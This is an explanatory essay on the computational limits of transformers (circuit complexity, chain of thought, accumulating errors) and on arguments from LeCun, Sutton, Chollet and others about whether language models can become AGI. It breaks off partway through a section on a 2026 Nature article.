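Suppose five cups stand in a row, ABCDE, and somebody swaps two at a time. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, and then swapping positions 3 and 5 gives CBEDA, with cup A at the far right. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, cup A ends up in the middle. Counting how often each swap occurred is therefore not enough to determine where A is after a thousand swaps.

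Counting is enough for some problems of this type. If a light switch starts in the off position, it is on after an odd number of flips, whatever their order, and a shallow circuit can compute its final state. Three or four cups also allow a shortcut, even though order matters, because their rearrangements can be broken down into a few counting problems. Rearrangements of five cups can't be broken down this way. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking five objects is complete for a class called NC1. Circuits for NC1 have gates with at most two inputs and depth that may grow in proportion to $\log n$. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be converted into this one, so a shallow method for five cups would give a shallow method for all of them.

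Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists widely believe, no transformer of fixed depth can give the right answer in a single pass for every sequence of swaps, however long. The same holds for tracking the pieces in a chess game when the notation names only the squares, and for tracking variables in a program. But nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, or even, as Merrill and colleagues note, the weaker statement that some polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0.

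Because $\log n$ grows slowly, a small increase in depth lets a network handle many more swaps. The network can combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, halving the number of rearrangements at each level. A thousand swaps need 10 levels, and a million need 20. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a proof that a transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically can handle problems of this kind without a chain of thought. A network with dozens of layers could therefore, in principle, follow a thousand swaps in one pass, but training would have to find the right weights. In the experiments of Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to combine rearrangements, but a single-layer recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, did.

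Recurrent networks perform more sequential steps on longer inputs, but this makes them slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this tradeoff is general, and that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models, such as Mamba, are a rival design that looks recurrent. Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions also stay within TC0, which supports this suspicion.

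The problem becomes easy if the model may write down the row after every swap. It writes CBADE, then CBEDA, and each new line requires only the previous line and one swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand lines. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reports that, in experiments, intermediate steps greatly raised accuracy on combining rearrangements, especially for networks with few layers.

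Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested language models that accept video on a similar task with three identical cups and five swaps. All the existing models they tested scored close to chance, including Google's Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 34% when guessing would score 33%. The limit of TC0 cannot explain this, since three cups and five swaps are far too few, and accuracy had already dropped sharply after one swap. Gemini-3-Pro did write out a list of swaps, but the list often named the wrong cups. Liu and Lee then trained a model called Molmo2 to write down the path of each object before answering, and its accuracy rose above 90%, so written steps did help once they recorded the right positions.

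### What chain of thought adds

How much a transformer gains from writing depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let $t(n)$ be the number of intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ and proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

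The middle term is the set of problems that transformers can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens. The left term is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and can carry out any algorithm. The right term is the set of problems it can solve in about $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps. The tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors.

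If $t(n)$ grows only like $\log n$, a transformer gains little. Unless a standard conjecture is false, it still cannot always tell whether a route leads from one place to another in a network of one-way streets. If $t(n)$ grows in proportion to $n$, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input symbol by symbol and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The five-cup game is such a machine, with one state for each of the 120 possible arrangements. If $t(n)$ may be any polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

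Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. Each new token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along the tape. To find the symbol in the current cell, the network adds up all the earlier moves, which gives the machine's position. It then finds the last time the machine was there and reads off what it wrote. Attention is well suited to such sums and searches. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers inside the network. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) later proved that transformers with softmax, the smooth form of attention in real models, can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens they write.

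These theorems allow very long chains, and some problems require them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows, for a simplified kind of attention, that many algorithmic problems need a chain at least proportional to the length of the input. Unless P = NP, no chain of polynomial length can solve NP-hard problems in general, but no ordinary program can solve them in polynomial time either. Even for an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of length $n^2$ has a million tokens and one of length $n^3$ has a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large network a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

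### What a finite context still limits

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can read at once; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. Li and Wang studied a transformer of fixed size that reads only the last $s(n)$ tokens but can keep writing as the oldest tokens drop out of the window. They proved that it can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with $s(n)$ cells of tape, up to a constant factor. The window therefore limits the transformer's working memory, and the length of its chain of thought limits how long it can compute.

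Some long calculations need little memory. To find out whether two stations in a railway network are connected, a program can move at random from station to station, storing only its current position and the number of steps taken. With a million stations, the position takes 20 bits. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) uses such a random walk to illustrate how a language model could reason for longer than its context window allows.

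A context window of fixed size still gives the model a fixed amount of memory. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries 17 bits, so a window of 256,000 tokens holds about half a megabyte. A model with no other storage cannot solve a problem that needs much more working memory than that, however long it writes. A laptop's memory is also finite, but far larger, and a harness that lets the model save and reopen files removes most of the difference.

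Reusing layers could also save space. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a network that runs the same block of layers $L$ times before producing each token. In the Turing-machine simulation, this shortens both the chain of thought and the required context window by a factor of $L$. GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly has recurrent depth, may use such a design.

### Combining two facts in one layer

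Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, examined a more everyday task. A prompt lists each person's mother and each mother's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition, which means the model must apply one function (mother of) and then apply another (profession of) to the result.

They proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably if the list is too long. When the layer processes the word "John", it collects information from all the sentences at once. What it collects from the sentences about professions cannot yet depend on the fact that John's mother is Helen, so it would have to be enough to answer for any woman on the list. With $n$ women and $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ ways to assign the professions, and recording one of them takes $n \log_2 n$ bits.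 A layer with $H$ attention heads (parts that each gather information separately), $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number can pass on only $H(d+1)p$ bits. The theorem therefore applies when

$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p.$$

For a layer with 16 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right side is 16,640, and the limit begins to apply at about 1,600 women. With 3,200 women, the layer must answer incorrectly at least 18% of the time, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

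A second layer can remove this difficulty, because the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues say that their composition theorems break down for multiple layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach by pairing a network of $L$ layers with a task that composes a longer series of functions. The proof counts how much information passes from layer to layer, so unlike the result about cups, it does not assume that TC0 and NC1 are different.

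Chain of thought helps here too, because a model can first write that Alan Turing was born in London and then look up the country. Peng and colleagues also proved that for a long series of lookups, a single layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as the square root of $n$. They connect their results with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, and give examples of models failing on short prompts. But the theorem does not explain those failures, since it concerns one layer and long lists. Peng and colleagues call such complexity results "mere warnings".

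### Errors that accumulate

Longer chains give a model more opportunities to make mistakes. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued in lectures since 2023 that this dooms systems that generate text one token at a time. If each step has probability $e$ of leaving the set of acceptable answers, and no later step can return to it, then the probability that all $T$ steps are right is

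$$P = (1-e)^T.$$

If each step has a 1% error rate, the probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 37%, but the probability falls below 0.005% again at 10,000 steps. A sufficiently long task will almost certainly fail at any nonzero error rate.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot correct them. Without independence, the average error rate is a poor guide to how often runs succeed. Suppose that one run in 100 goes wrong at every step because the model has misunderstood the task, while the other 99 contain no mistakes. The error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of runs succeed. Similarly, if a check catches 99 of every 100 mistakes and the model repairs them, the rate of remaining errors falls from 1% to 0.01%, and a 1,000-step run has about a 90% chance of success.

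This reply depends on how good the checks are. A computer can run a program to test it, but there may be no such test for a business plan. A chain can also be too long. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) mentions research in which accuracy rises with chain length up to an optimum and then falls, and which reproduces this pattern with a simple model of accumulating errors. LeCun's argument therefore identifies a real engineering problem, but it proves impossibility only for systems that cannot correct enough of their mistakes. His case for world models does not depend on this argument.

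### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025, a research team at Apple reported what looked like direct evidence of a limit on written reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves.
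- Checker Jumping: make $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers change sides along a line with one empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing: take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 samples per model for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models were ahead on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. Near that point, the reasoning models began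 to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. They concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus. The most damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures.

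Lawsen also objects that the full list of moves may be too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks in the Tower of Hanoi but not for 15. The table also shows what LeCun's formula would give for an assumed error rate of 1% per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Chance of no mistake at 1% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
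| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The output limit cannot explain the whole collapse because, as Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before they reached nine disks. He suggests that they stopped early to avoid a long answer, and quotes a model's output giving this reason. Ordinary mistakes could also produce a sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model with a constant error rate per move would go from frequent success to almost certain failure within a few disks. The original result is still meaningful under either explanation, because a person who understood the procedure and worked carefully could carry out the 511 moves that nine disks require, and these models generally did not.

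Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the procedure, a standard programming exercise they had probably seen in training, but not that they could carry it out themselves.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) later tested execution. Its system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers gave a small language model the procedure, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several separate answers. Because they supplied the plan and divided it into steps, the result provides little evidence about a language model's ability to plan. But it refutes the idea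 that accumulating errors must stop a language model long before a million steps.

### Which claims of impossibility follow

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps without writing out intermediate steps. More training data or wider layers would not change this, as long as the network's size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Anyone who expected AGI from ever larger networks that answer without intermediate steps would have to show that AGI does not require such tasks. A person would also struggle to follow a thousand written swaps at a glance, and would work through them on paper.

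A transformer that reads its own output falls outside the theorem about TC0. With suitable weights and enough steps and memory, it can run any algorithm, so the theorems do not show that language models are incapable of long sequential reasoning. If some computer program could be AGI, such a transformer could run it. An argument that transformers cannot be AGI because of what they can compute would therefore also have to rule out every other computer, as Penrose's does.

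The positive results do not show that AGI is near either. Like the universal approximation theorem, they prove only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, as the networks that failed to learn the cup task show. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the relation between these theorems and the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. The narrow impossibility claim therefore needs evidence about what transformers learn in practice, and about abilities that theorems about computing power do not measure, such as lasting learning from experience.

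## The case that language models lack necessary abilities

A transformer that could run any algorithm may still never learn the right one. Several prominent AI researchers think that language models lack an ability that general intelligence requires, and that more text and larger networks will not supply it. They name different abilities. Yann LeCun points to modeling the physical world, and Richard Sutton to learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Others point to learning lastingly after deployment, learning from little data, or forming abstractions that hold up when details change.

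These critics rarely doubt that machines can be intelligent. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) writes that machines will without question surpass humans eventually. He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialised.

### World models and planning

A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts how the current state of the world would change if a system took a given action. A system with such a model can plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing a sequence that leads to its goal. A person does this when she pictures how to tilt a sofa to get it through a doorway before she lifts it. LeCun says that agents built on LLMs go straight from a situation to an action. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of these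 agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

This is a fair description of a network that produces its next action in one pass. It is less fair to a model with a chain of thought, which can write down two possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and pick one. But these predictions are in words, which may describe physical detail poorly. Existing models that accept video also did badly in Liu and Lee's shell game.

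LeCun thinks that text leaves out too much, and supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the 2 million fibres of her optic nerves carry about 1 byte per second each:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 1 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

A typical LLM trains on $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens of about 3 bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that much. The child has therefore received slightly more data than the LLM. Two years earlier, LeCun (2024) had estimated that the child received 50 times as much. His figure for the LLM's training data has since grown by a factor of about 4.5, but most of the change comes from his lower estimate of how much data each nerve fibre carries, which was previously 10 bytes per second.

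The near-equality therefore depends on a rough estimate, and bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can get from data. Two successive seconds of vision are usually almost identical, while one sentence in a physics textbook may condense years of experiments. Blind children also learn about the world without data from the optic nerve. LeCun answers in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that touch supplies the data for them, but the optic-nerve calculation does not measure how much. The comparison does show that text is not the only plentiful source of training data, and developers can respond by also training LLMs on images and video.

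LeCun expects that to fail if the model has to predict video in the way it predicts text. Suppose a pencil balanced on its tip is equally likely to fall left or right. A network trained to predict a single value for each pixel and minimize the squared error does best by predicting the average of both futures. For a pixel that will be either 0 or 1, a guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5. The network therefore produces a blurred picture of two half-transparent pencils. Other methods, such as diffusion models, can produce one sharp future. LeCun objects to these as well, because a generative model must still account for every leaf and ripple, including details that nobody could predict or needs to know.

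His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the observation at time $t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, and a predictor $F$ estimates the next list from the current one and the action $a_t$. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\lVert F(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda R.$$

The squared term is the prediction error. $R$ penalizes representations that are too similar, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Without $R$, the encoder could give every scene the same representation, and the predictor would always be right without having learned anything.

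Planning with such representations is comparatively fast. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that one JEPA system needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that generates pixels. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

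*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presented a more ambitious version in October 2026. It stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead and more abstractly than the one below. The top level plans a coarse route to the goal. Each level's first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and the lowest level chooses the actual movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 73% of trials with three levels and in 18% with one. The upper levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the details of its legs. When all three levels had to share one kind of representation, the robot succeeded little more than half as often.

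Zhang and colleagues also tested the basic method on recordings of real robot arms in many different scenes, and it failed completely. The background of a scene is easier to predict than the arm, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the arm. JEPA ignores what it cannot predict, which may include the most important thing in the picture. The team fixed this failure by also training the network to infer, from two successive representations, the action that came between them. However, they have only compared the repaired system's plans with recorded human movements, and have not yet used it to control a physical robot. JEPA also needs far more data than a child does. V-JEPA 2, an earlier system, was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake.

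### World models inside text models

LeCun's results show one way to build a world model, but they do not show that LLMs lack one. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Melanie Mitchell (2023) describes an early experiment on this question with the board game Othello. The researchers generated 20 million sequences of random legal moves, wrote each move as a token such as F5, and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next token. They gave the network neither the rules nor any sign that the tokens came from a game, yet it learned to predict legal moves in sequences it had never seen.

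The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate networks used to extract information from another network's internal numbers. The probes could identify from these numbers whether a given square held a black piece, a white piece or none. This information might have had no influence on the network's predictions, so the researchers changed the internal numbers and checked whether the predicted moves changed. The results showed that the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

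Mitchell accepts this as proof that training on sequences can produce a useful internal model of a simple world, but she thinks an Othello board is very different from the world people live in. A humanlike model of Othello would also contain the rules, support reasoning about strategy and adapt to new versions of the game. A description of a real place, such as a kitchen, also leaves out nearly everything in it, whereas a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece.

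Agüera y Arcas makes a much bolder claim for language. He suggested to Musser that it is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. The term alludes to complete problems in complexity theory. Predicting text well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and people can give a system that understands language any task they can put into words. He accepts that humans are different, since people who lose their language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music, but he argues that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in LLMs.

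The comparison with complexity theory is incomplete. In complexity theory, a proof guarantees that a solution to the complete problem yields a solution to all the others, but stating a task in words gives no such guarantee. A cookbook can describe how dough should feel, but the reader still has to knead some to learn the feel. Agüera y Arcas's claim is strongest for work that people already do largely through text, such as law or programming, and weakest for perception and movement. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skills, so LeCun's examples of clearing a dinner table or cleaning a house count against LLMs only under the stricter definitions.

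### Learning from the consequences of one's own actions

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, covered his lecture at the university in May 2026 and reported his view that LLMs are a "dead end" for superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had questioned him at length about this view the year before, in *Richard Sutton*.

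Sutton considers intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals. A learner with a goal can tell whether an action was good by seeing what happens next. In the first stage of training, an LLM is trained on what people wrote in various situations, but it receives no feedback on whether writing that was a good idea. During a conversation, it can produce a guess about the user's reply, but a surprising reply does not change its weights, so Sutton does not count the guess as a real prediction.

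He also argues that an LLM merely mimics people who have a world model, and that imitation can't produce one. The Othello experiment is evidence against this as a general principle. The moves were random, so the network had no thoughtful player to mimic, but it still formed a model of the board because doing so helped with prediction.

Patel objected that LLMs do have goals once developers reward them for solving problems, and that such training had taken them to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. Programming falls somewhere in between, because a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message has acted and observed a consequence, although in an artificial world.

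In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes that last a single token. If a model chose the next token and received a reward of 1 for matching the text and 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be $p$, the probability it gave to the correct token. Ordinary training raises $\log p$, which also raises $p$. But the model's choice never affects what comes next, because the text continues as its author wrote it. Sutton considers that effect the essential part of experience.

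Pure observation also makes it hard to distinguish causes from correlations, as Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. Somebody who only watches a barometer cannot tell whether the needle brings the rain, but she can find out by moving the needle. However, learning through action often takes a huge number of attempts, and someone has to specify the reward. Dupoux and colleagues therefore want to combine the two, using observation to reduce the number of actions worth trying. Training on text followed by reinforcement learning is a crude version of this, but engineers decide when an LLM switches between them, whereas a child decides for herself.

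Sutton concedes that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. He expects this approach to fail because methods that relied on human knowledge have repeatedly done well at first and then lost to methods that made better use of growing computing power, a pattern he calls the bitter lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that LLMs illustrate both sides of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on what people have written.

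Developers hope to escape that dependence with synthetic data, which computers generate for training. Sutton calls this a big mistake because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. The interviewer replied that some self-driving cars had learned mainly in simulation. Javed, Sutton's former student, asked how many engineers had built the simulation and corrected its errors, and why the car could not learn from those errors itself.

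Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's own design, an agent that learns continually in all its components and keeps forming new abstractions. He and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. According to The Decoder, the company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Until such an agent exists, Sutton's case against LLMs rests mainly on the historical pattern. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning has narrowed the gap wherever a computer can check the outcome, but the gap remains wide for goals such as keeping a customer satisfied for years, where feedback is slow and hard to score.

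### Continual learning

Patel thinks the strongest version of Sutton's position is that LLMs cannot learn on the job. If so, developers will need a new architecture however far they scale the present one. Dupoux and colleagues agree that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and say that human experts do the learning for them by collecting data and building the next version. The paper lists the lack of lifelong learning among the main problems with the present approach. It also names Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as one of the prominent LLM builders who have suggested that returns from this approach may be diminishing.

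A company could keep training its model on each day's work, but the same weights store many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained for a week on invoices might get worse at chemistry. Sutton believes the problem is "totally curable". The company would still have to prevent users from teaching the model falsehoods and keep one customer's secrets out of its replies to another.

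Defenders of LLMs answer that a model can learn without changing its weights. Within its context window, it can pick up a new notation from a few examples, or abandon a failing approach to a problem and start again. A harness can also save notes to a file for the model to read the next day. Such memory can make a large difference within a task, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

When the interviewer from Sequoia Capital raised memory and in-context learning, Sutton replied that the weights never change and pointed to all the new concepts that had to form during training. Notes work well for facts and rules, such as a client's wish to be billed in euros, but an editor who has corrected ten thousand pages has learned something she could only partly write down.

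For the question of AGI, though, it should not matter where a system stores what it learns. An agent with fixed weights and excellent notes might keep improving at a job for a year, as a new employee does, and it would then have continual learning in every sense that matters to an employer. Fixed weights are a reason to expect such an agent to fail, but only months of actual work can show whether it does. By late 2026, external memory had partly made up for fixed weights in retaining facts and procedures, but developers still had to train a new version of a model to add skills and concepts that do not fit into notes.

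### Sample efficiency

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers skill alone poor evidence of intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises his 2019 proposal for a better measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, which is the ability to gain new competence from very little experience. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one needed 50 games to learn and the other 50,000. On Chollet's view, the player who needed 50 has shown far more intelligence. Likewise, a model's high exam score is weaker evidence of intelligence if the model practised on millions of similar questions.

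Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet, and would be more compact than a person and need far less text than a person reads. At the reading speed LeCun assumes, a person who read nine hours a day for 20 years would get through about a billion words, while a typical LLM trains on 20 trillion. LeCun's figure for a typical training set rose from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 30 trillion in 2026.

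This criticism conflicts with LeCun's calculation. If a four-year-old has taken in as many bytes as an LLM, children learn from different data, but not from less. A fair comparison has to count the same things for both. It could count everything each learner has ever taken in, which makes the two about equal before allowing for what evolution built into the child's brain. Or it could count only what each needs to learn a new skill. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 17 years of seeing and moving. An LLM that learns a task from three examples in its prompt similarly relies on all its earlier training.

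LLMs often need very few examples to learn a new text task, but they have no such advantage in physical tasks, and LeCun complains that agents need enormous numbers of demonstrations or massive simulation. The need for many examples matters more when data are scarce. A hospital has little reason to care how many X-rays a system needed during training, because the developer pays for the training once and can then copy the result. But a new disease provides few cases to learn from, and a question that nobody has studied may provide none. Chollet's measure is most relevant to AGI in such cases.

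### Robust abstraction

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that statistical pattern recognition is not enough for robust, compositional generalisation, a point Bakshi also discusses. Compositional generalisation means combining familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. For example, a child who understands "put the cup behind the box" also understands "put the box behind the cup".

A system can also reach the right answer by using the wrong feature. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell recalls a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions but are no help in diagnosing a patient.

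Mitchell's example for LLMs is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since small ones count too. Adding irrelevant details like this one made several models do far worse than on the original problems. Mitchell calls such abilities jagged, because success at one problem does not reliably predict success at a similar one. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

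Bakshi found equally uneven results for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on most tasks in a broad set of tests, but another study found that models did substantially worse when researchers reworded the questions adversarially. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. Testing people on altered problems would also help, since a tired pupil may well make the mistake of subtracting the five small kiwis.

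Astra's results in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap in abstraction has narrowed, but do not show that it has closed. A system with a high average score can still fail in baffling ways on easy variations, and Mitchell writes that such failures have persisted as the systems have improved.

### When is a system still a language model?

Most replies to these criticisms involve adding something to a language model, such as video, rewards, tools or files. If an agent with all of these met a demanding definition of AGI, enthusiasts could claim that an LLM had done it, while critics could claim that it had succeeded only because it was no longer just an LLM.

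Which of them is right depends on what the critic originally claimed. In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. The agent's success would not refute this, because the agent learned from more than language. But the claim also has little bearing on today's chatbots, which Mitchell describes as complex software systems and "not simply language models".

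LeCun and Sutton also make a stronger claim. LeCun advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs, and Sutton calls them a dead end, meaning that researchers will have to start again from somewhere else. That claim would be false if developers reached AGI by extending LLMs, however much they added. Patel thinks LLMs will probably reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision. He compares LLMs to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation.

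The same success could still show that a critic was right about a missing ability. Researchers could test this by removing or replacing parts of the agent. If the agent failed without its memory, the memory was necessary. If it planned just as well with a much weaker language model, the LLM was mainly a way of talking to it. The agent would support LeCun's view if a JEPA did the planning and an LLM handled the conversation, but would count against it if the LLM made the decisions and consulted files or a calculator.

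A harder case is a transformer that is first trained on text but keeps changing its weights while in use. If it became AGI, it would refute the claim that transformers cannot be AGI, but Sutton could fairly say that it succeeded because its weights were not fixed. He has estimated that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. Whether they are a dead end depends on whether developers can add the other three quarters to an LLM or have to start again without one.

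## The case that current language models already are AGI

People who make the arrival claim would reject Sutton's estimate that language models have only about a quarter of intelligence. They agree that the models have many of the gaps he and LeCun describe, but argue that a system can have general intelligence despite gaps, as people do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this case about the first popular chatbots in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made it about much stronger models in *Nature* in February 2026.

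### Generality without expertise

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it for almost any calculation, and it is now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expect people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals as the first AGIs, despite their flaws.

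Earlier AI systems did one job that engineers had chosen in advance. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that LLMs are general in five ways: in the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input and output they handle (such as text, images and sound), the languages they use, and their ability to follow new instructions. The last matters most to their case. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate", and ask for more. No engineer had to plan for this task, so the model's range extends to anything a person can describe.

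Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to information tasks that people can do, that can be put into words, and whose results can be measured. They also set a low standard for performance. The models of 2023 invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted that passing a bar exam did not qualify a model to practise law. Morris and colleagues therefore put this view at level 1, the lowest level of general AI on the grid.

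The comparison with ENIAC has a weakness. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any program, so a slow one can eventually do whatever a fast one does. Nobody has shown anything similar for intelligence, and a chatbot that writes bad legal advice may not write good advice even with more time to think. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Alan Turing would have applied his exact concept of universality for computation to intelligence.

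Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also deny that general intelligence begins at a sharp threshold. They argue that apparent jumps in ability can come from how tests are scored. Suppose a model is computing a sum with a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this probability rises from 3% to 59%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden breakthrough on sums. If general ability also grows steadily, no particular date marks the arrival of AGI, and part of the dispute is about where to draw the line.

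### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, ask for depth as well as breadth. They start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

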